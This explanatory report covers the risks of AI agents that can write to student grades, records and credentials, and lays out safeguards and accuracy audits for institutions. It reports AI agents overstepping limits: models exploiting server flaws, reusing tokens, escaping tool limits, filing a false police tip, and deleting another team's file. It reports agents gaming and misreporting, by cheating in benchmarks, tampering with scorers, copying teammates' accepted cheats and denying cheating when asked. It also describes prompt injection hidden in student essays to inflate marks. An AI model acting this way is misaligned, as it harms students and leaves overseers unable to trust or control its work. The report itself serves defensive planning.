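# AI agents with write access to student records, grades and credentials: risks, safeguards and audits

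## How a grade becomes an official record, and where AI agents now take part

Schools and universities keep official records of what their students study, the marks they get and the qualifications they earn. Until recently, each change to these records was made by a member of staff or by a program following a fixed rule. Software companies have now begun to connect AI agents to the databases that hold these records. An AI agent is a language model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out using software tools. Some agents can only look records up, while others have write access, which is permission to create, change or delete a record.

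An agent with write access can take over much clerical work, such as entering marks, posting credit from another college or lifting a block on a student's registration. It can also enter false information, which other people will then use to make decisions about the student's money, job or visa. How serious a false entry is, and how easy it is to undo, depends largely on which record the agent has changed, as the path of a single essay mark shows.

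### From an essay mark to a degree

A student uploads an essay to the learning management system (LMS), the software instructors use to run courses, collect work and keep a gradebook. Canvas, from the US company Instructure, is a leading example. The instructor or a teaching assistant scores the essay against a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, and enters 80 out of 100. This is a working score, which the instructor can still change, as can any assistant or administrator the institution has authorized. Instructors can also export the gradebook to a file and import it again, as Montana State University's *Grading Tools and Feedback* explains, so a spreadsheet error can change a whole column of scores. The main people who rely on a working score are the student, who may decide whether to drop the course because of it, and perhaps an academic adviser.

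At the end of term, the gradebook combines the scores by weight. If the essay counts for 20% of the course, cutting its score from 80 to 60 takes four points off the total, which can change the letter grade. The instructor checks the totals and submits final grades to the student information system (SIS), the institution's official database of enrolment, final grades and degrees. The institution produces transcripts from the SIS, and the final course grade held there is the grade of record.

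Permissions to change grades become stricter at this stage. Washington University in St. Louis revised its rules in July 2026, after its accreditor had raised concerns. Under the new rules (WashU, 2026), only the instructor can start a grade change while the grading window is open. Once the window has closed, the instructor or school must send a request to the central registrar's office, which makes the change. The university's individual schools can no longer make administrative grade changes themselves. Other universities have different rules, but it is common for the instructor to control changes at first and the registrar afterwards.

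Many more people rely on the grade of record than on the working score. Departments use it to decide who may take the next course and who goes on probation. Financial-aid offices in the US check grades and completed credits to see whether a student is making the satisfactory progress that federal aid requires. Colleges that sponsor student visas must tell the immigration authorities if a student stops studying full time, so a course withdrawal recorded by mistake may do an international student more damage than a wrong grade.

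The transcript is a printout or data file of what the SIS holds. To fix an error, the registrar normally corrects the underlying record rather than the transcript and issues a new copy. The old copy stays with whoever received it, such as an employer, a graduate school, or a board that licenses nurses or teachers. The last step is the degree. Registrars' staff confirm that a student is ready to graduate, a task WashU assigns to them in its SIS. The university then issues a credential, meaning a diploma, certificate, licence or digital badge stating that a person has met a standard. A digital signature can show that a credential is genuine, but not that the grades behind it were deserved.

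Some entries skip the first half of this process. When a student transfers from another college, the registrar posts credit directly into the SIS based on the other college's transcript. WashU's schools still review these requests, but only the central office can post the credit. Vendors have designed several of their agents for this job.

US law treats nearly all of this as education records, meaning records that directly relate to a student and that a school or a party acting for it maintains. A working score in the gradebook generally qualifies, just as a diploma does.

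### How an agent acts on a record

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a program that turns some of that text into requests to other software. Suppose an instructor asks an agent to enter essay marks. The program gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the details it requires. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured text that names one tool and fills in the course, assignment, student and score. The program passes this to Canvas through its application programming interface (API), which accepts requests from other software. Canvas carries out the request and returns a result, which the model receives as text and uses to produce the next call, until the task is done.

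Canvas accepts the request because it comes with an access token, a digital key that lets software act in a system with the rights attached to that key. Users of Canvas MCP, an open-source project that connects AI models to Canvas, create a token in their Canvas account settings and put it in the program's configuration. Some institutions don't let students create tokens. A token may have a scope, the list of actions it permits. If nobody has narrowed the scope, an agent with an instructor's token can do whatever the instructor can. Canvas can check that the token is valid and that its owner may grade this course, but not whether the owner would have given that score.

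Some agents need no token because they operate a web browser or a whole computer. University of Kansas' *AI Agents* warns that these can see the user's screen and share the user's login permissions. An instructor who runs one while signed in to the gradebook in effect gives it their own access to the gradebook, whatever the institution has decided about tokens.

An agent can be involved in a record to four degrees:

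- Reading: the agent looks up records and reports on them, but can't alter anything.
- Drafting a change: the agent proposes a score or an entry, and a person decides whether to put it in the record.
- Writing after approval: the agent makes the change itself, but only once a named person has accepted it. That step is human approval.
- Writing alone: the agent makes the change, and people find out afterwards or not at all.

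*Toward Self-Driving Universities* (Koubaa, 2026) proposes similar levels of autonomy for university administration, modeled on those for self-driving vehicles. The levels make most sense if an institution applies them to an agent's individual actions rather than to the whole product. The same agent might post course announcements on its own, draft essay scores, and have no access to final grades.

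An agent needs the same access to write after approval as it does to write alone. The difference is a step in the software, which can be as small as one setting. Canvas MCP has a tool that grades a batch of submissions and offers a dry run, a preview that changes nothing. Canvas MCP's *Open Source MCP Server* advises users always to do the dry run and check the grades before running the tool normally. But the dry run is off by default, according to the tool's description in Glama's *bulk_grade_submissions*, a listing in a directory of such tools. If the model leaves the setting out of its tool call, the grades go straight into Canvas, unless the program around the model requires the user to confirm first.

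### What Canvas's own tools do

Instructure sells two AI tools related to grading. The first, IgniteAI Agent, carries out plain-language requests in Canvas "on a user's behalf" (Instructure, *IgniteAI Agent for Canvas*, 2026). It can call more than 500 Canvas APIs. Administrators got it early in 2026 and US instructors on 11 March, according to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes* (2026). Instructure extended it to other regions on 30 March. An administrator has to turn it on, with a separate setting for teachers. Free access ended on 30 June in the US and on 30 September elsewhere, and the agent now requires a more expensive Canvas subscription.

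In a help page current in April 2026, Instructure stated that the agent would not modify grades in the gradebook or grade student work, and that it could take only actions that the user had the right to take. The company presented the rule on grades as a deliberate choice. It listed other limits as things the agent couldn't do yet, including multi-step operations across large sets of courses. According to ListEdTech's *InstructureCon 2026* (2026), the agent no longer had this last limit by the company's conference in mid-2026. It could restructure modules across 50 courses at once, or find every student who had scored under 70% on a quiz and send them review material. ListEdTech, a market-research firm, mentions no change to the rule on grades in its account. Instructure paid for the travel of the account's author.

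The rule against the agent changing scores is useful, but it must depend on how Instructure has built the agent, because instructors are allowed to change scores and their permissions wouldn't stop it. Instructure could therefore remove the rule in an update. The rule also doesn't cover everything that affects a grade. For instance, the agent can move due dates, and in a course with automatic late penalties, a new due date can change students' scores even if nobody edits the gradebook.

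The other tool, Grading Assistance, works inside SpeedGrader, the Canvas screen on which instructors mark work. It compares a text submission with the rubric and "drafts feedback and suggested scores" (ArohiDesai, writing for Instructure in *IgniteAI in Action*), which the instructor can then edit, accept or ignore. In the terms above, it drafts a change. It became generally available on 18 April 2026 and is off by default. According to Instructure (2026), an institution can turn it on for everyone, for one department or for a single course. The design leaves the decision to the instructor, but instructors with 200 essays to mark may not reconsider each suggested score.

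Documented use of AI agents is much more limited than the marketing suggests. Instructure's *More Time Teaching, Less Time Tasking with IgniteAI Agent* names two users at Hinds Community College in Mississippi. One, a biology instructor, had the agent write course pages for a new textbook edition and noticed that it asked for confirmation before making changes. The other had it build a module with a discussion prompt and a quiz. Neither example involves grades. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Canvas IgniteAI Feature Preview*, the university let its staff try six IgniteAI features between March and June 2026 but left out Grading Assistance.

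Palmer (2026) reported in *Higher Ed's AI Integration Overhyped, New Data Shows* that no AI tool was among the 100 outside tools universities had connected to Canvas most often, according to a count by Instructure. The count leaves out Canvas's built-in features, so it doesn't measure how many instructors use IgniteAI. Instructure also surveyed 1,125 people in education. According to ListEdTech, between 88% and 94% of them were sceptical of AI for high-stakes grading or academic decisions.

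### Other agents that can reach the gradebook

Instructure's rule applies only to its own agent and does not stop an instructor from giving a Canvas token to an agent made by someone else. Canvas MCP uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, so it works with many AI assistants. It offers 58 tools that read Canvas data and 27 that write it. Several of the write tools enter grades, and the project advertises that an instructor can grade more than 90 submissions in one call. In one of its examples, a short program checks each student's notebook of code and gives 100 points to any notebook without errors.

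The project has sensible protections. It can replace students' names with pseudonyms before the model receives them. It can also keep a structured log similar to an audit log, which is a record, protected from alteration, of who or what changed which data, when, and the old and new values. The project's log is off by default, and whether anyone could alter the file depends on where the user stores it.

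Probably few instructors grade this way, though the number is hard to tell. skills.sh's *Canvas Bulk Grading* (2026), a set of instructions that guides an agent through the grading, had 203 installations after it first appeared in March 2026, and an installation doesn't prove that anyone used it on real students. Still, a single instructor with a token can have an agent grade, and the institution may not know. The agent changes the working score, which becomes a grade of record when the instructor submits the final grades. The instructor's check at the end of term may therefore be the only human approval the score gets.

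### Agents in student information systems

Vendors are more ambitious in the SIS. Ellucian, which supplies systems to about 3,000 institutions, launched a new platform called Ellucian Student on 21 April 2026. Ellucian (2026) says that its agents automate work across departments, guided by a catalogue of nearly 10,000 higher-education workflows. It's unclear how many of those an agent can carry out, since listing a workflow in a catalogue doesn't mean an agent can automate it. Ellucian's *AI That Knows, Not Guesses* gives a different figure of more than 1,000 processes "encoded into the platform".

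A scenario in Ellucian's *Deterministic by Design* shows most clearly what the company has in mind. A student can't register because of an unpaid balance and a missing clearance from an adviser. The agent identifies both holds, sets up an approved payment plan and starts the advising process. Once the student has met the conditions, the hold clears and the agent completes the registration, with "no staff coordination required". The agent is writing to the official database on its own, though under rules the institution has set. Ellucian names no customer in the scenario. The company also lists graduation clearance among the technology's uses, which would involve an agent in the step just before a degree is awarded.

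*What We Learned at Ellucian Live 2026* (2026), by SIG, a consultancy that attended Ellucian's conference, describes the approach a little differently, as one that "keeps humans in the loop". Perhaps the two descriptions apply to different tasks, and a buyer would need to find out which applies to each.

Ellucian calls its AI deterministic, which McConahay (2026), a consultant with AACRAO, the US association of registrars and admissions officers, explains as following fixed rules so that the same input always gives the same output. That makes the system predictable once it has chosen a process, but it must first work out which process a request in ordinary language calls for. If it chooses wrongly, it will correctly follow the rules of the wrong process. McConahay's own concern is incomplete data. Most universities spread a student's record over several systems, and a workflow that lacks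 part of it can reach decisions that are "technically executed but factually wrong". Because no person reviews these decisions, the errors may not surface until they have done real damage. This is a prediction, and McConahay cites no case in which it has happened. ListEdTech's *The Future of HigherEd* (2026), also written after the conference, similarly left open how well the plans would work in practice.

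Workday, another SIS vendor, has an agent for transfer credit. AACRAO's *Modernizing Transfer Credit in Workday Student* (2026), a webinar announcement, describes one part that processes transcripts and another that helps with credit decisions. Workday promises that these will save staff time. At least one office appears to be using AI in this area already. TondroAI, which sells AI to registrars, reports that an office in Oklahoma now processes 50 transcripts in 12 minutes. This is the vendor's own figure, and it doesn't measure accuracy.

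The best-described and most cautious deployment is a pilot that the University of Arizona began in early 2025 for the coaches who support its online students. According to the university, the agent reads data from the LMS and enrolment data from the SIS, but it can write only to the system where coaches record their dealings with students. It can therefore leave a wrong note about a student but can't change a grade.

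No institution is publicly known to let an AI agent write grades of record unattended. That is weak evidence that none does, since a university that had tried it would have little reason to publicize it. The products are moving towards more action with less supervision, and agents seem likely to handle holds, registrations and transfer credit unattended before they handle grades that way.

### Four ways a record can go wrong

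An agent may misjudge the work. It may read the right essay, have every permission it needs and enter the score in the right place, but still give the wrong score. For example, it may be too harsh on an unusual argument or on a student who writes in a second language. Access controls will not catch this error, because the agent was authorized to do everything it did.

A grading agent may judge well until someone manipulates it. Students write the material it reads, and an essay can contain a prompt injection, which is text written so that a model reading it treats it as an instruction. For example, a line in white type on a white page might tell the model to award full marks. Experimenters have raised marks with tricks of this kind. If the agent only drafts scores, the worst result is a bad suggestion. An agent that records scores without a person's approval, using an access token that covers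 the whole course, might also change other students' marks.

In a mistaken action, the agent's judgement is sound and nobody has interfered, but the agent puts the score against the wrong student, enters 18 out of 20 as 18 out of 100, or clears a hold based on last week's data. People make these mistakes too, but they tend to make them one at a time, while the batch tool in Canvas MCP processes five submissions at once by default.

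Finally, a person or an agent may have access that they shouldn't. ListEdTech reported that the attacker who broke into Canvas in May 2026 used an exposed API key, which didn't require an AI agent. An agent can also have too much access without any theft, as when it needs to read one course but holds a token that can write to all of them. Excessive access makes theft more damaging, because a thief gets whatever rights the token has. Canvas MCP's bulk-grading instructions call for the token of an instructor or teaching assistant. Anyone who copies that token from the computer where the agent runs can enter marks under its owner's name until somebody cancels it.

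## Deciding which changes an agent may make

It is easier to decide which changes an AI agent may make to student records one at a time than to decide on write access as a whole, since one agent may both comment on essays and post credit towards degrees. An institution can list every change the agent could make, rate the harm a wrong one would do, and choose among the four degrees of involvement for each: reading, drafting, writing after approval and writing alone. It then has to build those choices into the software, because agents don't always follow their instructions.

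### Listing and rating the writes

The list should start from the agent's access, because vendors describe what an agent is for, which is often less than what it can do. For an agent that works through tools, someone has to check the tools and the scope of the access token. Some writes, such as moving a due date or changing a quiz's maximum score, are easy to miss because people don't think of them as grading.

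Nobody can write out a list of permitted changes for an agent that works through its user's signed-in browser, which is a good reason to keep browser agents out of the student information system altogether. In its June 2026 advisory, the University of Kansas lists changed grades among the mistakes that agents can carry out before anyone can intervene. It tells staff not to let agents control active sessions in critical systems, such as clinical, HR, finance and research systems. Those examples don't include student records, but the same reasoning covers them.

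Each write then gets three ratings:

- Consequence is low if only people in the course rely on the entry, medium if other offices in the institution act on it, and high if outsiders do, such as employers, licensing boards or immigration authorities.
- Reversibility is easy if staff can restore the old value before it matters, hard if the student or an office may already have acted on the wrong one, and impossible if the effects have left the institution. Hard counts as a medium rating and impossible as a high one.
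- Reach is the largest number of students the agent could affect before a person noticed. Up to one class is low, several courses medium, and anything larger high.

The worst of the three ratings determines what the agent may do. Averaging them would let low reach offset a high consequence, but a wrong final grade harms a student just as much whether or not other students' grades are also wrong. If all three ratings are low, the agent may write without approval. If the worst is medium, it may write after approval. If one or two are high, it may only draft changes and gets no write access to that record. If all three are high, it should only read.

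| Write | Consequence | Reversibility | Reach | Most the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posting feedback without a score | Low | Easy | Low | Write alone |
| Entering a quiz score | Low | Hard | Low | Write after approval |
| Changing a final grade | High | Impossible once a transcript has gone out | Low | Draft |
| Awarding transfer credit | Medium | Hard | Low for a known course, high for a new one | Write after approval for a known course, draft for a new one |
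| Lifting a hold | Medium | Hard | Low to medium | Write after approval, with an exception for payment holds |
| Conferring a degree | High | Impossible | High | Read |

These are judgements, and a careful registrar might set some of them one step higher or lower. They are also maximums, so an agent that hasn't yet shown it can do the task accurately should get less authority.

Errors in feedback are relatively harmless because the instructor can post a correction and no calculation depends on the feedback. Errors in quiz scores can add up. If each of ten quizzes counts for 2% of the course, a score 50 points too low on one quiz takes one point off the course total. An agent that misreads the same kind of answer on all ten takes off ten points, and the student may have dropped the course by then. The rating should therefore cover everything the agent will enter during the term.

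For a final grade, the agent can prepare a change request with the old grade, the new grade and the instructor's reason, and a person then makes the change.

What an agent may do with transfer credit depends largely on whether faculty have already ruled that the other college's course is equivalent to one of their own. If they have, the agent only has to match the two courses, and a staff member can approve the result. If faculty have not yet assessed the course, the first decision may become the rule for every later student from that college.

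Whether an agent may request a hold's removal without staff approval depends on the kind of hold. A payment hold depends on a fact that the institution's systems can check. The agent can request its removal, and an ordinary program can remove it only if the payment has arrived. A mistaken request then does little harm, so the agent can make it without staff approval. An adviser's hold depends on somebody's judgement, so the office that placed it should approve its removal. Staff should take more care when removing a hold that blocks transcripts than one that blocks registration, because they can restore the hold but can't recall a transcript once it's sent.

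For degrees, the agent can list students who seem to lack a requirement. Staff still need to do their own check, because the list will omit any student whose missing requirement the agent overlooked.

### Why instructions are not enough

Telling an agent never to change a final grade may not be enough to prevent it from doing so. There is now fair evidence that agents sometimes do things nobody asked for, although none of it comes from a registrar's office.

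Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* on 9 October 2026. It describes actions the models took on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to escape the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. The server belonged to a university, according to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026).

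Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) shows how a list of prohibitions can leave gaps. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the police tip form with an invented sighting. A list of prohibitions for a grading agent would have gaps too. For instance, an agent barred from editing a grade might change the points used to calculate it.

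Only part of this applies to a registrar's system. Claude was on the open web, in some cases with a very loose task, whereas a registrar's agent should have a short list of tools and a specific job. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but, as Rijo points out, it gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, so a registrar can't estimate how often to expect them. Anthropic's response may be more transferable. It limited access rather than rewording an instruction, cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour.

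An Anthropic assessment of incidents in cybersecurity tests found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Registrars who test an agent on a copy of the student information system should therefore make sure that the copy has no connection to the live database, and not rely only on telling the agent which one it is using.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and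 Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) is 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

Something similar could happen in a university. An agent told to get every grade in by the deadline might enter zeros for missing work, and one told to shorten a queue of holds might just lift them. But a registrar shouldn't multiply these percentages by the number of grades in a term, because the scenarios presumably offer a shortcut and many routine entries don't. The differences between models are more informative. The highest rate here is nearly 80 times the lowest, so a buyer should ask which model runs the agent and whether the vendor can replace it without notice.

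Asking the agent afterwards what it did is a poor safeguard, so the evidence of what changed has to come from the database. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mainly anecdotal. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports, mostly from programmers' sites. A language model sorted the reports, and nobody has verified them. In 43.4% the agent was overeager, meaning it did more than the user wanted, and in 17.2% it did something destructive, compared with 6.0% for cheating of the kind Gray Swan tests. About four in five of the reported incidents caused little or no damage, while 3.4% caused irreversible or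 critical harm. Because people post about surprising failures, the collection can't show how common such failures are. It does suggest that users complain more often about overeager agents than about cheating.

### Giving the agent its own identity

The first technical limit is a separate account for the agent. If the agent works through an instructor's login, anyone looking at the gradebook later will have trouble telling its entries from the instructor's. If it has its own account, the institution can give it fewer rights than the instructor has and can suspend it without locking the instructor out. Canvas's built-in agent acts for a user instead of through a separate account.

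The Canvas breach of 2026 shows what can happen when hostile material reaches a session with broad rights, although no AI agent caused it. The newsletter On EdTech relays the account that Instructure gave customers in a webinar. On 22 April an attacker submitted a support ticket containing a linked file with hidden code. When a customer service representative opened the ticket on 25 April, the code ran in the representative's signed-in session. Between 28 and 30 April the attacker used the representative's privileges to take many institutions' data through Canvas's APIs. Instructure detected the activity on 29 April and had revoked the access by 30 April.

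Instructure declared Canvas fully operational on 6 May. The next day, the attacker used a second flaw of the same type, in the discussion feature, to put a ransom note on roughly 300 Canvas accounts. ListEdTech's report that the attacker used an exposed API key may describe part of the same attack. One of Instructure's fixes was to stop scripts on a page from generating access tokens, which suggests the attacker's code may have generated one.

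The representative's job was to open messages from strangers, in a session that could reach far more than one ticket required. A grading agent also has to open whatever students submit. It is more vulnerable in one respect, because the attacker needed a bug in Canvas to make a browser run text as code, whereas a language model has no firm boundary between the text it reads and the instructions it follows. The account that opens students' work should therefore have as few rights as possible, and none over other courses.

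The breach doesn't show that outsiders can alter grades in Canvas. On EdTech describes stolen data and defaced pages but doesn't mention whether grades were altered. Instructure said it had no evidence of several other things, such as movement from Canvas into its other products, but the newsletter notes that they could still have happened. On 7 May the attacker did write the styling that displayed the note. It is not public whether the representative's privileges in April extended to scores. An institution could check for altered grades by comparing its gradebooks with copies from before 25 April and asking instructors about any unexplained changes. The US Education Department has also written to Instructure about the breach, which is a matter of privacy law.

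Many institutions waited days before letting people back into Canvas, and some did their own checks first. They should likewise be able to switch off an agent without waiting for the vendor to decide whether there is a problem, and keep it off until they have done their own checks.

### What a scope can restrict

The next step is to narrow what the agent's account can do. Learning Tools Interoperability (LTI) is a standard for connecting outside tools to an LMS, maintained by the standards body 1EdTech. The part that deals with grades, 1EdTech's *Assignment and Grade Services*, has four scopes:

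- Managing columns: the tool can create, change and delete its own columns in the gradebook.
- Viewing columns: the tool can look up its columns but not alter them.
- Reading results: the tool can see the current grades in its columns.
- Posting scores: the tool can send scores to its columns.

With any of these scopes, a tool can neither see nor change the rest of the gradebook, which is a big improvement on an instructor's token. An agent that can only post scores to the column for its own quiz can't change the essay marks, even if it goes wrong. The LMS can also grant different scopes in different courses.

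Institutions should grant the scope for managing gradebook columns sparingly. Instructure includes it in a sample configuration for Canvas, alongside the scopes for reading results and posting scores. A tool that only fills in an existing column doesn't need this scope and could use it to delete the column. The tool could also change the column's maximum score, and an LMS that accepts the change should rescale every student's result. 1EdTech notes that letting a tool create columns requires more trust.

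Within the agent's own columns, no scope limits which students it may score, what values it may enter or how many scores it may post. It can overwrite a score that it sent earlier. If it sends an update with no score, the LMS should clear the old one, and a blank comment likewise clears the tool's previous comment. The LMS must accept scores above the maximum, which allows extra credit but means that the standard doesn't block a score of 85 out of 20. An LMS can add its own checks. D2L's Brightspace, for example, stores scores sent this way only for users whose role allows grading, but this doesn't stop a score from going to the wrong student.

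The standard does let an agent draft grades. Each score has a status, and one status means that the grade is pending and needs human intervention. 1EdTech describes how an LMS could then flag the cell in the gradebook so that the instructor can open the submission and finish the grading. But the tool sets the status, so an agent with permission to post pending scores can also post final ones unless a program between the agent and the LMS sets the status instead. These controls do not apply in the SIS, so final grades, holds and degrees need limits there too.

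Access tokens should also expire quickly. In the Canvas breach, whatever access the attacker gained on 25 April still worked three to five days later. If tokens last only an hour, a thief has to keep getting new ones, which gives staff more chances to notice. Short expiry helps much less if the thief controls the program that requests the tokens. According to On EdTech, LTI 1.1 relies on secrets that the LMS and the tool share, while in LTI 1.3 the tool proves its identity with a private key. Tools using LTI 1.3 therefore generally didn't need new credentials after the breach.

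Finally, the model shouldn't be able to read the token. The surrounding program can attach it to each request. Claude reused access tokens in some of the incidents Rijo describes, and an agent that can read a folder of configuration files may find a key with more permissions than its own.

### Wrong student, wrong term, wrong batch

An agent can stay within its scope and still record a correct mark incorrectly. Each score sent through LTI includes a code for the student, and the LMS cannot detect when the agent has used the code of another member of the class. Each score also includes a maximum. If a student earns 18 out of 20 and the agent sends 18 out of 100 to a column worth 20 points, the LMS will normally rescale it to 3.6.

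An agent can easily confuse one academic term with another because courses are largely copies of earlier ones. When an LMS copies a course together with its gradebook columns, 1EdTech requires the LMS to keep nearly all of the columns' details, including their names. This year's "Chapter 5 Test" may then look exactly like last year's, and an agent that searches by name can pick the old one.

Errors in a batch of changes can be hard to see. If the agent misaligns a list by one row, every student gets a neighbour's score, but each score looks plausible and the class average barely changes. A summary such as "32 scores entered, average 74" would look normal.

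A dry run can catch many of these mistakes if it shows the reviewer the student's name and number, the course and term, the item, and the old and new values for each change. A final grade changing from B to F, for example, stands out. When an agent enters scores for the first time, there is no old value to compare, so the dry run should link each score to the student's submission. The reviewer can then open a few submissions and check whether the scores match.

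The program also has to make exactly the changes the reviewer saw. If the model generates the scores again for the real run, they may differ from the preview, so it is safer for the program to save the previewed list and apply that. Before each change, it should check that the current value still matches the old value in the preview, and stop if somebody has edited the record since. It should also require the dry run, which Canvas MCP's bulk-grading tool does not.

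Caps limit the damage from errors that other safeguards miss. An institution can restrict the number of changes in a run or a day, and also their size, so that a final total can't move by more than, for example, five points without a separate approval. If an agent gets 0.5% of entries wrong, it will make about 50 errors in 10,000 entries, and a cap won't lower that rate. But if the agent misreads a column and gets every entry wrong, a cap of 30 changes means 30 wrong records instead of 10,000. The cap has to be in the program that passes on the agent's requests, where the model can't change it. When the agent reaches the cap, it should stop and wait for a person, because if the queue resumes automatically an hour later, the errors can continue.

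### Separating the proposal from the change

The strongest arrangement uses two accounts. The agent's account can read the records it needs and add proposed changes to a queue, but it can't write to the gradebook or the student information system. A named person reviews the queue, and a simple program with its own account then writes only the approved changes. Someone who took over the agent completely could propose changes but not make them. They couldn't skip the review, though the reviewer might miss a false change.

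Experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) give reason for caution about using another AI agent to review changes. The 20,111 agents, running on six leading models, could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did if the cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

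These agents were doing their own tasks, not approving grades, so the percentages don't apply directly. But a reviewing agent would spend its time reading another agent's work, including any shortcuts that agent took. An AI reviewer may be useful for flagging odd entries, but the account that makes the changes is better run without a language model. The agents also shouldn't keep rejected proposals where they can read them later.

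### The case for wider access

These limits slow the work, and delay can also harm students. A student who waits three days for someone to approve lifting a hold may lose a place in a course they need to graduate. If the speed TondroAI reports for transcripts is accurate, it would substantially help an office with a backlog in August. Staff could spend the time saved on unusual cases or on talking to students.

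Wider access might also reduce clerical errors. When an agent only drafts, a person may have to retype its work, and someone copying 20 transfer courses into the SIS will sometimes make mistakes. The two-account arrangement largely avoids this problem without giving the agent write access, because a person approves the list and the program copies it exactly. It is unclear whether agents make fewer mistakes than staff, since the vendors' figures are about speed.

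Let c be the minutes it takes to check an entry, p the share of entries that are wrong, q the share of wrong entries that the check catches, and L the minutes it takes to fix an error that gets through. Checking saves staff time overall if p × q × L is greater than c. Suppose a transfer-credit entry takes two minutes to check, the check catches half the errors, and fixing one later takes three hours. Checking then saves time if more than about 2.2% of entries are wrong. For a quiz score that takes 20 seconds to check and five minutes to fix, with the same catch rate, the threshold is about 13%. These inputs are invented, and an office would have to use its own. The formula also leaves out the harm to the student, which for an error in a transcript or a degree can be far more serious than the loss of three hours of a clerk's time.

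The case for giving agents wider access is strongest for payment holds and known transfer courses, where there are many entries, the rules are clear and delays do harm. It is weakest for final grades, where mistakes matter most and an agent would save little time because instructors probably change few grades after the term ends.

An institution can test an agent on one kind of change before letting it make those changes without approval. For a term, staff review each change the agent proposes and count how many they correct. If they check 300 and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, by a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of checks). This assumes that staff would have noticed any errors and that the 300 are typical. That result might justify letting the agent make that one kind of change without approval, under a cap. If the vendor then switches to a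 different model, the count should start again.

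## Testing whether the agent's grades are accurate and fair

Checking 300 proposed changes works for transfer credit because each entry is either right or wrong. Essays have no answer key, so an institution can only compare the agent's scores with those of competent markers, who often disagree. A test of grading therefore has to measure how much the agent's scores differ from the markers' scores and how much the markers' scores differ from each other. The institution should run this test before instructors see any of the agent's scores, even as suggestions, because a busy instructor may accept a wrong one.

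### Setting up the test

The agent should be tested on past work from the courses where it will be used, since results from elsewhere may not carry over. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' marks with the official marks on 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. Agreement was far higher at Cambridge than at Manchester Metropolitan, and no model or prompt was best at all three universities.

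The sample should cover many assignments, because a model that misinterprets a question may misgrade most of the answers to it. It should span the full range of marks, with extra pieces of student work from near the pass mark and from any small group of students whose results the institution wants to examine. Staff then have to weight the overall results to reflect the normal mix of student work. They should also use one part of the sample to adjust the prompt and report results only on the rest. Corsi and colleagues used 20% for adjusting the prompt and 80% for reporting results.

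At least two people mark each piece of work without seeing the student's name, the original mark, the agent's score or each other's marks. Markers who see the agent's score first may give marks closer to it, which would make agreement look better than it is. The original mark can't replace a blind one because the instructor may have known whose work it was. A third marker can settle large disagreements.

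Tests should run the agent exactly as it will run in service, with the same model version, instructions and file types. Most published studies give a model the text of an essay and ask for a mark, so they don't show whether an agent opens the right attachment or can read a scanned table.

Small tests can't measure rare errors precisely. If the agent gets 4 of 200 pass decisions wrong, the best estimate of its error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. If it gets 20 of 1,000 wrong, the estimate is still 2%, but the plausible range narrows to 1.2% to 3.1%.

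### Measuring agreement

Four measures cover most of what an institution needs to know about the scores as a whole:

- Exact agreement is the share of pieces to which two markers give the same score. It depends heavily on the scale, since it's much easier to agree on one of five letter grades than on a mark out of 100.
- Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) measures how much better two markers agree than chance would predict, and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.
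- Mean score difference is the average of the agent's score minus the human's. It shows whether the agent is harsh or lenient overall, but errors in opposite directions cancel out.
- Standardized difference between groups shows whether the agent treats one group more harshly than another. Staff calculate the mean score difference for each group, subtract one from the other and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores. If the agent marks one group a point too low and another a point too high, and the standard deviation is 10, the result is 0.2.

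The last measure uses the gap between the agent's marks and a human's because two groups' average marks may differ for reasons unrelated to the agent. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, which checked the scoring engine for the state's school tests, also used exact agreement and QWK.

The formula for QWK is:

QWK = 1 − Σ(w × O) / Σ(w × E)

The sums run over every possible pair of scores, i from the first marker and j from the second. O is the share of pieces that received that pair of scores. E is the share that would be expected to receive it if each marker gave their usual mix of scores but assigned them at random. The weight w is (i − j)² / (k − 1)², where k is the number of possible scores, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

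None of these measures takes account of the pass line. The scores below are invented, with a pass mark of 50:

| Student | Human | Agent | Human result | Agent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 37 | Fail | Fail |
| B | 46 | 48 | Fail | Fail |
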